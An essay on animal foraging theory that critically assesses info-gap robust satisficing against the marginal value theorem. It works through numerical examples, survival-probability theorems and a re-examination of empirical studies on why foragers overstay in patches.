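| Minutes left | Expected gain from staying | Expected gain from moving | Expected gain given up by staying | Error that both options tolerate at a need of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 50 | 50 | 65 | 15 | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 140 | 40 | 80% |
| 200 | 200 | 290 | 90 | 90% |

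With 25 minutes left, a need of 20 is most of what the bird expects to find, and the extra robustness of staying protects it against errors of a plausible size. But staying gives up only 2.5 units, so the maximizer's choice to leave has nearly the same result. With 200 minutes left, staying gives up 90 units, but at any need below 20 both options can tolerate errors of 90% or more. So when the two foragers disagree, either little food is at stake or the extra robustness would matter only in an extreme famine.

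The choice also depends heavily on the estimates. At a need of 10, the bird stays if it estimates the other patches at 1.5 units a minute, but moves if it estimates them at slightly more than 2. An estimate about a third higher reverses the choice, although the model rates both options as safe against errors of more than 80%. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, a web page whose author has campaigned against the method since 2006, makes this dependence its main objection. Info-gap theory is meant for cases in which the estimate may be little better than a guess, yet it measures robustness outwards from that estimate. Carmel and Ben-Haim could reply that a maximizer relies on the same estimates and does not allow for any error in them. This is true, but the robust satisficer's patch may still not be the safer one, because its robustness is measured from estimates that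 may be wrong.

### Changing the assumptions about error

The result depends on what the model assumes about error. Ben-Haim gives a general rule from which we can calculate the effect of other assumptions. Write $v$ for the estimated gain from an option and $\sigma$ for the size of the error in it. The robustness of the option is then

$$\frac{v-G_{\min}}{\sigma}.$$

The option with the higher estimated gain is less robust at some levels of need only if its ratio of estimated gain to error, $v/\sigma$, is lower. In the original example, the stayer expects to gain 100 units and a 100% error reduces its gain by all 100, so its ratio is 1. The mover expects to find 150 units but gain only 140 after the energy used on the journey. A 100% error reduces its gain by 150, so its ratio is about 0.93. If the journey used no energy, both ratios would be 1 and the richer option would always be more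 robust.

The marginal value theorem usually treats travel as lost time. If the journey took ten minutes and no energy, a mover would expect 1.5 units a minute for 90 minutes, or 135 units in all, and its robustness would be 1 − need/135. The richer option would again be more robust at every level of need. The two foragers therefore disagree only because travel uses energy even if the animal finds nothing.

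Carmel and Ben-Haim describe $c$ as an estimated cost but allow for no error in it. If the cost could be wrong by the same fraction as the yields, a forager that moved might lose more on the journey than estimated and also find less food. Staying would then be more robust when the forager needed up to about 33 units, instead of 20.

The assumption of equal fractional error in both places matters more. Carmel and Ben-Haim suggest allowing less uncertainty about the current patch than about one the animal has not visited. Suppose the bird's error about its current patch is always half as large as its error about the others. If we measure robustness by the error in the other patches, the robustness of staying doubles. At a need of 50, robustness is now 1.00 for staying and 0.60 for moving, so the robust satisficer stays instead of moving. The need at which the two options are equally robust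 rises from 20 to 80.

A small change in the other direction removes the disagreement. If the error about the current patch is more than roughly 7% larger than the error about the other patches, moving is the more robust option at every level of need.

| Assumption about error | Robustness at a need of 10 (stay / move) | Robustness at a need of 50 (stay / move) | Staying is more robust at needs below |
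|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fractional error in both yields | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 20 |
| Same, with equal error in the travel cost | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 33 |
| Current patch half as uncertain as others | 1.80 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 80 |
| Current patch 10% more uncertain than others | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.60 | never |
| Equal absolute error, in units a minute | 0.90 / 1.30 | 0.50 / 0.90 | never |

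It is unclear whether an animal knows its current patch or the average patch better. It can see and taste the food in its current patch, which should make that estimate more exact, but an average over many patches may be steadier than the future yield of any one of them. Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) point out in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* that foragers may learn the quality of a habitat from the patches they have already visited. An animal that has just arrived in a valley knows little beyond the patch in front of it, while one that has fed there for weeks may know the average well.

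The last row of the table replaces fractional error with absolute error, so the yield of either place could be wrong by the same number of units a minute. A bird that stays can then tolerate an error of $(\tilde g_0t-G_{\min})/t$, and one that moves can tolerate $(\tilde g_1t-c-G_{\min})/t$. The option with the larger estimated gain always tolerates the larger error, so the robust satisficer does what the maximizer does. In the example, moving is more robust by 0.4 units a minute, however much the bird needs.

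Either kind of error could occur in nature. If scalar utility theory is right about how animals remember amounts of food, fractional error is a reasonable description of their memory errors. If a competitor takes half a unit a minute from whichever patch the forager feeds in, absolute error is the better description. Carmel and Ben-Haim give no biological reason for choosing fractional error. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* quotes a passage in which Hayes and colleagues (2013) ask anyone who applies info-gap theory to explain why it should suit the particular case. The foraging model needs such an explanation, because without fractional error there may be nothing to test.

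### Depletion and repeated decisions

Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, lists the assumptions of the standard patch model, in which a fully informed forager meets patches one after another at random intervals, and each patch yields less as the forager feeds. Carmel and Ben-Haim drop the assumption of full knowledge. They also assume that patches yield at a constant rate and that the forager makes one choice for all the time left, instead of moving through a series of patches.

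Assuming a constant rate makes staying look better than it is. If the bird's current patch holds only enough food for another 30 minutes at 1 unit a minute, a stayer can expect 30 units in the next 100 minutes, not 100. At a need of 10, the robustness of staying falls from 0.90 to 0.67, well below the 0.87 for moving, and staying is more robust only at needs below 2.5 units. Depletion also affects the mover, which will have to make further journeys as each new patch runs out. With four journeys instead of one, its robustness at a need of 10 would also be 0.67. The original formulas omit both effects, so a real forager in a habitat of small patches could have a $G_\times$ far from the one they give.

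The original model fits a choice between large feeding areas better than a choice between bushes. *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2021) separates these two problems by how fast the animal uses up the food. If the food runs down so slowly that the animal can ignore the loss, the problem is called habitat choice, and the best strategy is to find a rich area quickly and stay there. If each find noticeably reduces what is left, the problem is when to leave a patch, and the marginal value theorem applies.

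The assumption that the decision is final also matters, because an animal that stays now can still leave later. Suppose the bird needs 10 units and stays until it has gained 20, then moves. With 20 units, it can make the journey and still meet its need, even if it finds no food at the other end. If it never gains 20 units, it stays all day. It therefore meets its need whenever a bird that always stays would, so its robustness is also 0.90. If the estimates are right, it leaves after 20 minutes and ends with 130 units, 10 fewer than the maximizer and 30 more than the bird that never moves.

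Under this rule, the bird still stays longer than a maximizer would, which was the main prediction of the 2005 model. But the rule avoids most of the loss that came with robustness in that model, which was large only because the original choice covered the whole 100 minutes. The rule works less well when the bird's need is high. A bird that needs 50 units would have to collect 60 before leaving, and it would be less robust than one that moved at once.

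An animal can also learn while it waits, but the estimates in the 2005 model never change. In Kilpatrick and colleagues' model, the forager knows in advance how common rich and poor patches are, but not which kind it has entered. It finds food at random times, and each find is evidence that the patch is rich, though it also leaves less food there. Each long gap is evidence that the patch is poor. The forager updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule and leaves when its estimate of the patch's yield falls below a threshold. In habitats where food is scarce or patches are hard to judge, even this ideal learner stays longer in poor patches, and leaves rich ones sooner, than a fully informed maximizer would.

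A forager can also stay longer in a patch without seeking robustness. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* describes a forager for which extra food is worth less when its average intake is high. When food is plentiful, this animal has little to gain by looking for a better patch and may care more about avoiding danger, so it stays longer. The robust satisficer also stays longer when its need is low, but this forager stays because surplus food is worth little to it, and that reason does not depend on how wrong its estimates might be.

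## How robustness relates to the probability of survival

A bird that stays in a poorer patch because that choice tolerates slightly larger errors in its estimates gives up food for robustness. This helps the bird only if the more robust option is also more likely to keep it alive, as the third premise claims. The definition of robustness does not guarantee that, because robustness measures how wrong the estimates can be before an option fails, while the chance of survival depends on how often they are that wrong.

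*When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2011) proves three theorems about when robustness and the probability of survival rank an animal's options in the same order. Ben-Haim calls them proxy theorems because, under their conditions, an animal that knows no probabilities can choose by robustness instead. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) is a journal version.

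### A forager with one uncertain site

Ben-Haim illustrates the theorems with a simpler forager than the one in the 2005 model. It has $T$ hours left before nightfall and needs $G_{\min}$ units of energy to survive the night. Its present site yields $g_0$ units an hour, a constant rate that it knows exactly. It estimates that another site yields more, $\tilde g_1$ an hour, but the true rate $g_1$ may differ from the estimate by an unknown multiple of some typical error $\sigma$. The forager chooses how long to stay, $t$, before it moves for the rest of the day. Moving takes no time or energy, so its total gain is $tg_0+(T-t)g_1$.

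In Ben-Haim's figures, $T$ is 1, the known rate is 1, the estimated rate at the other site is 1.1 and the typical error is 0.1. If the unit of time is an hour, he compares a bird that leaves after 24 minutes ($t=0.4$) with one that leaves after 6 minutes ($t=0.1$). By these estimates, the bird that leaves later gains 1.06 units and the other gains 1.09. A maximizer prefers the earlier departure, and if it could choose any time, it would leave at once and expect 1.1 units.

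Whether either bird survives depends on how little the new site can yield before the bird falls short. To reach its need, the bird must find

$$g_1\ \ge\ g_0-\frac{Tg_0-G_{\min}}{T-t}.$$

The bird would gain $Tg_0$, here 1 unit, by staying where it is until dark. If it needs less than this, it has some slack. When it stays longer before moving, that slack is spread over fewer hours at the new site, so it can tolerate a lower rate there. If it needs more than $Tg_0$, it has a deficit to make up at the new site, and the later it arrives, the higher the rate it needs.

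The table gives the results for needs of 0.9 and 1.05 units. Robustness is measured in typical errors, so a robustness of 2.7 means the new site could yield 0.27 less than the estimate and still meet the bird's need. The last two columns give the chance of survival if the true rate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The curve is centred on the bird's estimate in the first of these columns and on 0.9 in the second, which would mean the bird was badly wrong about the new site.

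| Need | Leaves after | Lowest rate that meets the need | Robustness | Survival if the true rate averages 1.1 | Survival if it averages 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24 minutes | 0.83 | 2.7 | 99.6% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 6 minutes | 0.89 | 2.1 | 98.3% | 54% |
| 1.05 | 24 minutes | 1.08 | 0.2 | 57% | 3% |
| 1.05 | 6 minutes | 1.06 | 0.4 | 67% | 6% |

The bird that needs 0.9 units is safer leaving later, and the bird that needs 1.05 is safer leaving earlier, wherever the bell curve is centred. The curve's shape doesn't matter either, because under any distribution the true rate is at least as likely to exceed a low threshold as a high one. So a bird that needs less than $Tg_0$ is safer staying longer, and one that needs more should leave at once. This is the energy budget rule again, with the known site as the constant source of food and the new site as the variable one.

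When the two birds need 0.9 units to survive, neither has to take any risk. A bird that stays for 54 minutes collects its 0.9 units and survives even if the new site is bare. It can then spend the last six minutes at the new site and expect to end the day with 1.01 units, a little less than the maximizer's 1.1. In this model, the maximizer and the robust satisficer disagree only when a completely safe option exists.

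### Why the two rankings agree

Ben-Haim's theorem for this kind of case has two main conditions. First, the outcome must depend on one uncertain number and either always rise or always fall as that number rises. For example, more food at the new site always means a larger gain. Second, neither the probability distribution of that number nor the sets that describe the uncertainty may depend on the animal's choice. Both options must also have some robustness, and the sets must grow without jumps.

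The proof uses the lowest acceptable rate for each departure time, and the bird survives if the true rate is above it. The robustness of a departure time is how far the uncertainty sets can widen around the estimate before their lower edge falls to this rate. A lower acceptable rate therefore means both more robustness and a better chance that the true rate is high enough for the bird to survive.

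Ben-Haim states that ranking choices by robustness and by probability of survival gives exactly the same order. This requires some chance that the true rate falls between the two choices' thresholds. Suppose the new site yields either nothing or 2 units an hour, with equal chance. At a need of 0.9, a bird survives half the time whether it leaves after 6 minutes or after 24, although one choice is more robust. Under the theorem's conditions, then, the more robust choice gives a probability of survival at least as high as the other's.

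For the two-site forager, robustness is the estimated rate at the new site minus the lowest acceptable rate, divided by the typical error. The estimate and the error are the same for every departure time, so they can't change how the departure times rank. A bird that estimated the new site's rate at 1.5 units an hour, or its typical error at 0.3, would still rank the two departures in the same order. The animal doesn't need probabilities because its one source of uncertainty affects all its options in the same way.

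### Two uncertain sites

The forager in the 2005 model is uncertain about the yields of both its current patch and the others. Its survival depends on the first if it stays and on the second if it moves. Ben-Haim considers it a mild condition that only one number be uncertain, because an analyst can often combine several uncertainties into one, such as an investor's total return. The forager's uncertainties could be combined into its total gain, but the odds of a given gain would then differ between staying and moving, which breaks the other condition.

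The premise can still hold if $x$, the true yield of a place divided by its estimated yield, has the same distribution in the current patch and the other patches. By the formulas of the 2005 model, a forager survives if $x$, in the place where it feeds, is at least one minus the robustness of its choice. In the example with a need of 10 units, the stayer therefore survives if its patch yields at least 10% of the estimate, and the mover survives if the other patches yield at least 13%. Under this assumption, staying is at least as safe. So Carmel and Ben-Haim's equal fractional errors are harmless only if the real fractional errors have the same distribution in both places.

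Suppose that they are, and that they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30%. The stayer fails on about 1.4 days in a thousand and the mover on about 1.9. If the bird faced the same choice on each of a hundred winter days, it would survive the winter about 87% of the time by staying and 82% by moving. That advantage would matter to a bird that had no use for the 40 extra units it expects from moving each day. But it comes entirely from yields about three standard deviations below the estimate, where a bell curve is not very reliable.

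A change in the odds can reverse the result. Suppose that on 5% of days a flock empties the current patch as soon as the bird has decided, and that on other days the patch yields what the bird expects, while the other patches are empty on only 1% of days. The bird then survives 95% of days if it stays and 99% if it moves. Its estimates and robustness figures have not changed, so the robust satisficer stays and dies five times as often as the maximizer. These odds are plausible because the forager has been feeding in the current patch, perhaps with competitors, while its estimate for the other patches is an average over many places that are unlikely to fail together.

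Ben-Haim acknowledges in an appendix to his paper that a more robust option need not be more likely to succeed. Robustness measures how far conditions can be from the estimate with the option still sure to succeed, but a less robust option may also succeed in many circumstances farther away. In the patch example, moving succeeds whenever the flock has emptied only the current patch. He also cites a 2009 doctoral thesis by Lior Davidovitch, which showed that theorems linking robustness to the probability of success need very strict conditions.

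### How much the animal has to know

Ben-Haim's most general theorem allows both the true probability distribution and the uncertainty sets to depend on the choice. Robustness and the probability of survival then rank the options the same way if and only if the distribution and the sets are "coherent", which means roughly that the sets shift and widen from one option to the next as the distribution does. One way to ensure coherence is to measure each option's error on a scale that gives every option the same distribution of errors, such as standard deviations when the errors are normally distributed.

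If we count errors in standard deviations, robustness equals Stephens's z-score with the sign reversed. For a bird that needs 20 units, the earlier sources A and B then have a robustness of 1 and about 0.67, which correctly ranks A first. If the bird instead assumed errors of equal size in both sources, B would seem twice as robust, because B's mean exceeds the need by 10 units and A's by only 5. The bird would then choose B, where it is more likely to die.

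To rank such options correctly, the bird must know how much each one varies. It doesn't need to know the full distribution, and Ben-Haim rightly points out that the same scale works for several families of curves. But it does need to know something about the size of its errors, and according to the second premise it lacks that knowledge. So the less a forager knows about how wrong it may be, the better the second premise fits it and the less reason we have to believe the third.

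Ben-Haim replies that the animal need not know any of this consciously. He argues that agents whose uncertainty sets happen to match the real odds survive more often, so trial and error or adaptation will tend to produce such sets. This could happen, but the argument needs the link between robustness and survival to show what selection favours, and here it uses selection to explain the link. A process that can tune an animal's uncertainty sets to the real odds could also tune its departure times directly, without any measure of robustness. Ben-Haim writes that robust satisficers "will tend to dominate in uncertain competitive evolution", but he also notes that his paper "does not deal with evolutionary processes per se". His theorems concern the chance of meeting one requirement, and whether a type spreads also depends on what the survivors do next.

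### Whether robust satisficing is a kind of maximizing

When the theorems hold, the robust satisficer chooses the option with the highest probability of survival. Nonacs and Dill rejected Ward's claim that optimal foraging theory lacks rival hypotheses, because biologists can test rival hypotheses about which currency an animal maximizes. By their reasoning, the robust satisficer is a maximizer whose currency is the probability of survival.

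Carmel and Ben-Haim come close to conceding that robust satisficing is a form of optimizing. Their three-step argument for robustness ends by calling maximal reliability "an optimal selection strategy". They also describe the trade of energy for robustness as Pareto optimization, a search for options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. They foresee the objection that satisficing with poor information is just optimal foraging under a constraint, and reply that a strategy aimed at the largest gain may have little or no robustness. This reply distinguishes their forager from one that maximizes intake, but not from one that maximizes its chance of survival.

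The claim that a strategy of maximal intake has zero robustness is too strong. In the two-site example, the bird that leaves after 6 minutes expects 1.09 units, and its robustness is zero if it must have all 1.09, because any shortfall would be a failure. But every option has zero robustness against its own estimate, including the later departure, whose estimate is 1.06. The bird needs only 0.9 units to live, so it can miss the maximum without starving. Against that need, the earlier departure tolerates an error of more than twice the typical size.

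Callebaut defends satisficing on other grounds. He objects that Nonacs and Dill describe the global optimum as a kind of axiom, which makes it untestable. He also takes up Winter's 1964 argument that anyone can describe any behaviour as maximizing after the fact, but a theorist who treats satisficing as an optimal search must explain how the chooser learned the relevant probabilities and found the right search procedure with its limited means. Simon's satisficer avoids this problem because it takes the first option that is good enough.

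Robust satisficers do not avoid complex calculation. The forager in the 2005 model has to estimate the yields of both places, the energy used on the journey and its own need, then compare the options and choose the best. This is harder than the maximizer's calculation. A defender can say that the animal follows a rule of thumb with the same effect, but defenders of the marginal value theorem have always said this about their forager too. Simon's simpler satisficing procedure is no substitute, because the bird that used it in the opening example stopped at the lawn, the least robust of its three choices.

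### Robust satisficing as advice

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, turn from describing how animals behave to advising people how to decide. They argue that in many decisions nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to the outcomes, so a person who tries to maximize expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes) may be deceiving herself. They advise her to decide what outcome would be good enough and choose the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. For example, someone who wants a million dollars at retirement should look for the investment strategy that reaches that amount under the widest range of conditions, which may not be the one with the highest estimated return.

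Moshe Sniedovich, the Melbourne mathematician who wrote the web page of questions and answers on info-gap theory, attacked a preprint of this paper in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010). His review is polemical and appeared on his own website, but readers can check its main points.

Sniedovich argues first that satisficing and optimizing differ in style, not substance. A saver who wants a million dollars can score each strategy by its return, counting any return above a million as exactly a million. If any strategy reaches the goal, the highest-scoring strategies are the ones a satisficer would accept, so maximizing the score amounts to satisficing. He adds that Ben-Haim's book on info-gap theory used the term "robust-optimizing" in its 2001 edition and changed it to "robust-satisficing" in 2006.

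His second point is that maximizing robustness is a case of the maximin rule, the choice of the best worst case, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced around 1940. To put the forager in this form, let it choose both an option $s$ and a size of error $\alpha$, and then let nature choose the worst yields $g$ within that error:

$$\max_{s,\alpha}\ \min_{g\in U(\alpha)} f(s,\alpha,g),\qquad f=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } G(s,g)\ge G_{\min}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

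The forager scores $\alpha$ if it meets its need even with the worst yields in the set, and zero otherwise. Its highest possible score is the robustness of its most robust option.

Ben-Haim accepts that a modeller can always represent one kind of chooser as the other, but he denies that they decide alike. In the two-site example, a bird that always prepares for an error of 0.2 plans for the new site to yield only 0.9 units an hour. In that worst case it would gain 0.94 units by leaving after 24 minutes and 0.91 by leaving after 6, so it leaves later, whatever its need. If it needs 1.05 units, it survives 57% of the time, compared with 67% if it left earlier. A robust satisficer takes its need into account and leaves earlier. Ben-Haim's contrast holds if the worst-case chooser compares amounts of food, while Sniedovich's equivalence holds if it scores its options as in the formula. Sniedovich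 has the stronger argument about classification, since the formula describes a maximizer.

The classification does not decide whether the advice is good, and Sniedovich has a more damaging objection to the advice itself. Schwartz and colleagues recommend the option that succeeds under the widest set of circumstances, but info-gap robustness measures only the distance from the estimate to the nearest value at which an option fails. In Sniedovich's example, an uncertain number could take any value and is estimated to be zero. The first option succeeds only between −1 and 1. The second succeeds everywhere except from 0.9 to 1 and from −1 to −0.9. The info-gap rule ranks the first option higher, although it fails almost everywhere, because the second option's nearest failure is slightly closer to the estimate.

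More food never hurts the two-site forager, so if one rate is high enough for survival, all higher rates are too. The option that is more robust near the estimate therefore also succeeds over more of the whole range. Sniedovich allows that the two measures sometimes agree, but says that users of the theory must show this case by case. The inequality shows that they agree when only one site is uncertain.

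For the 2005 forager the two measures can disagree. Suppose the bird needs 50 units, does not trust its estimates, and knows only that each place yields between 0 and 3 units a minute. It survives by staying if the current patch yields at least 0.5, which covers 83% of the range, and by moving if the other patches yield at least 0.6, which covers 80%. Staying therefore lets it survive in the wider range of circumstances, because travel time always raises the rate it needs. Under the info-gap rule it should move, but only because it estimated 1.5 units a minute for the other patches and 1 for its own. Moving is the right choice if those estimates are informative, but there is no reason to move if they are little better than guesses.

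Some users of info-gap theory have responded by assuming that values farther from the estimate are less likely. This helps, but it is an assumption about probabilities, and it does not address cases where two estimates differ in quality.

Sniedovich also objects that Schwartz and colleagues take the good-enough outcome as given. A higher requirement always means less robustness, so a saver can't sensibly settle on a million dollars before she knows how much robustness she would give up for it. The bird at dusk doesn't have this problem, because the cold determines how much energy it needs. In this respect, robust satisficing suits foraging animals better than investors.

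The advice to prefer a robust option when probabilities are unknown adds little support to the claim about survival. A person may be reasonable to follow it if she can do no better with what she knows, but how many such people reach their goal still depends on the real odds. Likewise, an animal that chooses a patch sensibly on poor information still finds no food if the patch is empty.

### Which maximizer the robust satisficer has to beat

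Much of the dispute comes from using "maximizer" for two different strategies. Carmel and Ben-Haim argue against a forager that maximizes its intake, but the threshold-seeker is also a maximizer, because it maximizes its chance of survival. The table compares both with the robust satisficer in the two-site model, assuming the true rate at the new site is normally distributed with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

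| Need | Maximizer of intake | Robust satisficer | Threshold-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Leaves at once: 98% survive | Stays at least 54 minutes: all survive | Stays at least 54 minutes: all survive |
| 1.05 | Leaves at once: 69% | Leaves at once: 69% | Leaves at once: 69% |
| 1.2 | Leaves at once: 16% | No preference: between 0% and 16% | Leaves at once: 16% |

The robust satisficer is more likely to survive than the intake maximizer when its need is low. It can never do better than the threshold-seeker, which by definition has the best chance of survival available, but the proxy theorems give conditions under which it does equally well. Its possible advantage over the threshold-seeker is that it needs less information. It loses this advantage in the two-site model, where the inequality gives the threshold-seeker the safest departure time without any knowledge of the odds.

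At a need of 1.2 units, every option has zero robustness and the theorem does not apply. A robust satisficer that broke the tie by staying until dark would certainly die. In the example of the emptied patch, the maximizer outlives the robust satisficer even though the need is low, because the richer place, which it prefers, happens to be less likely to fail.

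## Why foragers stay in patches longer than predicted

Animals may choose by robustness even if it does not always keep them alive. The robust-satisficing model predicts that an animal whose need is low will stay in a poor patch after a maximizer would have left. Animals do often stay longer than a maximizer would, and Carmel and Ben-Haim offer this as evidence that most foragers are robust satisficers. But biologists have several other explanations for overstaying, and the studies Carmel and Ben-Haim used cannot show which explanation is right.

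### Two readings of the same studies

Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, collected 33 studies that compared animals' behaviour in patches with the theorem's numerical predictions. In seven, the animals departed from the predictions, but he could not tell in which direction. In the other 26, the animals on average stayed longer than predicted in 19, left earlier in two, departed in both directions about equally in two and matched the theorem in three.

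Nonacs thought the direction of the errors mattered more than their number. If the theorem were merely imprecise, animals should leave too early about as often as too late. In that case, 19 or more of the 21 one-sided results would point the same way in only about one of every 4,500 such surveys. That calculation assumes the studies are independent, which is not quite true because several used the same species. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the pattern.

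Carmel and Ben-Haim started from Nonacs's table. They left out the seven studies with no clear direction, another with very few data and another with equivocal data, then added two new ones, for a total of 26. They counted 19 studies with longer stays as support for robust satisficing, four as matching the theorem and three as fitting neither model. Since 24 of the 26 studies were already in Nonacs's survey, the two counts of 19 rest largely on the same evidence.

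The two tables sometimes describe the same experiment differently, for example in Cassini and colleagues' studies of armadillos and guinea pigs (1990) and of guinea pigs alone (1993), Munger's study of horned lizards (1984) and Tome's study of ruddy ducks (1988).

| Study | Result according to Nonacs | Result according to Carmel and Ben-Haim | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armadillos and guinea pigs, 1990 | Stayed too long in 15 of 42 trials; every error was in this direction | Significant departures always in staying too long | Robust satisficing |
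| Guinea pigs, 1993 | Matched the theorem in 12 trials, stayed too long in 6 | Stayed longer than predicted | Robust satisficing |
| Horned lizards, 1984 | Average close to the prediction, slightly too long | The same | Theorem |
| Ruddy ducks, 1988 | Close to the prediction, with most misses from staying too long | Consistently stayed longer than predicted | Robust satisficing |

Nonacs describes the lizards and the ducks in nearly the same way, yet Carmel and Ben-Haim count the duck study for robust satisficing and the lizard study for the other side. They also count a study of parasitoid wasps for their own model, while noting that the study gave no data to support the claim. Moving the ducks, the 1993 guinea pigs and the wasps out would leave 16 of the 26 studies in the robust-satisficing column, so overstaying would still be the usual result. But in many of these studies the overstaying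 was small or happened only in some trials.

Going by the settings that Nonacs lists, only six of Carmel and Ben-Haim's 26 studies took place in the field, although they describe their evidence as coming from numerous field studies. Three of the six match the theorem, two support robust satisficing and one fits neither. Six studies are too few to show that wild animals overstay less than captive ones, but most of the evidence for overstaying comes from cages, aviaries and tanks.

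### What the count can support

The model predicts longer stays only when the animal's need is small compared with the energy it uses in travelling. Nobody measured the need in any of the 26 studies, and Carmel and Ben-Haim say this was not feasible. Instead they argue from the animals' circumstances that the need was small. In some experiments the animals had as much food and water as they wanted, in others the experimenters held them at 80 to 90% of their original weight, and no one reported a death in any of the studies.

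An animal with unlimited food has almost no need left to meet, while one that has lost a fifth of its weight is hungry. All the animals survived, so they met their needs, but those needs may not have been small compared with the time and energy that travel took.

In the most artificial experiments, trained animals responded to lights or pressed bars, so "travelling" to a new patch took time but probably very little energy. In the earlier example, a journey that used 10 units made staying more robust at needs below 20. If the journey used 0.1 units, staying would be more robust only at needs below 0.2. An animal that still overstays noticeably in such an experiment probably does so for another reason.

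Three of the 19 supporting studies followed parasitoid wasps and fruit flies looking for places to lay their eggs, not for food. A female wasp does better by finding many hosts, but she won't die that night if she finds too few, so it is unclear what her survival threshold would be.

Carmel and Ben-Haim's test also has too few comparison cases. By their own standard, the theorem fails if animals overstay when the model's conditions hold and not otherwise. But they judged that nearly all 26 studies met the conditions, which leaves almost none for checking whether animals leave on time when the conditions fail. If the conditions did hold throughout, the four studies that match the theorem count against robust satisficing.

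The survey tests only the direction of the error, although the model can also predict its size. A robust satisficer leaves when the yield of its patch has fallen to a fraction $f=G_{\min}/(G_{\min}+c)$ of what it expects elsewhere, so an observer can work out its need from the moment it leaves:

$$G_{\min}=\frac{f}{1-f}\,c.$$

An animal that leaves when its patch yields half as much as the others must therefore have a need equal to the energy cost of the journey. One that leaves at 90% must have a need nine times that cost. Crowley and colleagues found that bluegill sunfish stayed between 4% and 157% longer than the theorem predicts, depending on the conditions. We can find a need that would produce almost any such figure. The fit would support the explanation only if the need inferred from the fish's behaviour agreed with one measured separately.

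One result in Nonacs's table bears more directly on the theory. Kamil and colleagues found in 1993 that blue jays overstayed more if they had eaten before the trial. A robust satisficer would do this, because food eaten earlier reduces how much it still needs. But other models in which hunger affects a forager's choices make the same prediction.

The effect of a rich habitat is less clear. A robust satisficer meets its need sooner where food is plentiful, so it should overstay more there. Lima's downy woodpeckers overstayed more in richer habitats, and Cassini's armadillos and guinea pigs overstayed in 10 of 21 trials in the better environment and 5 of 21 in the poorer one. But Hansen and Green's pigeons overstayed more when the habitat as a whole was poorer.

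### Predators and energy reserves

Nonacs's own explanation is that the theorem leaves out too much of an animal's life, such as the need to avoid predators and how much energy it has stored. He simulated how long an animal should stay in a patch when these things matter.

His simulated patches have 20 hiding places, of which 12, 8 or 4 hold prey at the start. The forager searches one hiding place at random in each time step. It uses 1 unit of energy per step and gains 5 from each prey item. It can store up to 50 units and starves at zero. Moving to another patch uses 1 extra unit and carries a 5% risk of death.

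Some patches also hide a predator that waits for its prey. The risk of meeting it is 10% in the first step and falls by about 18% with each safe step, because a patch where the forager has fed undisturbed probably has no predator. A forager that moves to a new patch faces the first-step risk again.

We calculate that a forager ten steps into a patch has about a 95% chance of surviving the next five steps if it stays. If it moves, its chance of surviving the journey and the first five steps in the new patch is about 66%. Staying can therefore be the better choice even after the patch has become much poorer than average.

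Nonacs used stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last time step, to find the best action for every combination of stored energy, remaining prey and danger. He then simulated 20,000 foragers that followed this strategy and compared them with foragers that followed the marginal value theorem. He repeated this for animals that only had to survive, parents feeding young and animals looking for mates. The table shows how successful the foragers following the theorem were, as a percentage of the success of those following the best strategy.

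| Conditions | Survival | Feeding young | Finding mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden predators, danger falls with time in the patch | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| The same, with all dangers ten times smaller | 75% | 79% | 97% |
| Constant danger everywhere, no extra danger in travel | 98% | 99% | 91% |

When predators were hidden, a forager that maximized its intake lived only about a fifth as long as one that accounted for danger and its own reserves. In every set of conditions, the best strategy was to stay at least as long as the theorem predicts, and longer in some patches. Foragers with large reserves generally ate patches down further before leaving, which fits the behaviour of the prefed jays.

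The longest-lived foragers also stored less energy than the intake maximizers, by 15 to 25% in the main conditions. Some modellers dispute this result and think such a difference appears only if fat makes an animal easier to catch. If Nonacs is right, his result supports the argument's first premise, because the animals that survived best were not the ones that gathered the most food. But his forager knows the dangers and the amount of food exactly, so it stays longer to maximize its chance of survival and not because of errors in its estimates.

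Most of the animals in the survey had no predators to fear, which is the main difficulty for this explanation. Nonacs notes that without predators, the best strategy for survival is close to maximizing intake. A defender can reply that caged birds still follow rules that evolved in the wild, where moving was dangerous, and this is plausible for wild-caught starlings. Biologists explain in the same way why Caraco's juncos gambled when gambling could not help them, and both explanations are equally hard to refute with the laboratory results alone.

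The model predicts, and field biologists could check, that the kind of predator matters more than the overall level of danger. A desert rodent can lower its risk from a rattlesnake by staying in a patch that has proved safe. It can't lower its risk from an owl that way, so it should forage roughly as the theorem predicts and hide for more of the night. When Nonacs added a safe refuge to the model, his foragers spent 48% of their time in it if danger was constant, but less than 1% if danger fell with time in the patch.

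Some foragers may also overstay because they maximize a different quantity from the one the theorem assumes. Kacelnik watched starlings collect mealworms for their chicks and found that a model in which parents maximize the energy available for the chicks' growth predicted their visits best. The parents stayed longer than the theorem predicts, although they were doing well at raising young. Carmel and Ben-Haim dropped this study and one other from Nonacs's list.

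### Errors in timing and in judging patches

Animals may also overstay because they cannot time their departures exactly. In the example of the flowering bushes, a bird that leaves at the best time averages 6 units a minute, one that leaves a minute too early averages 5.5, and one that leaves a minute too late averages 5.7. Because leaving late lowers the average less than leaving early, a bird with poor timing might do well to aim a little late.

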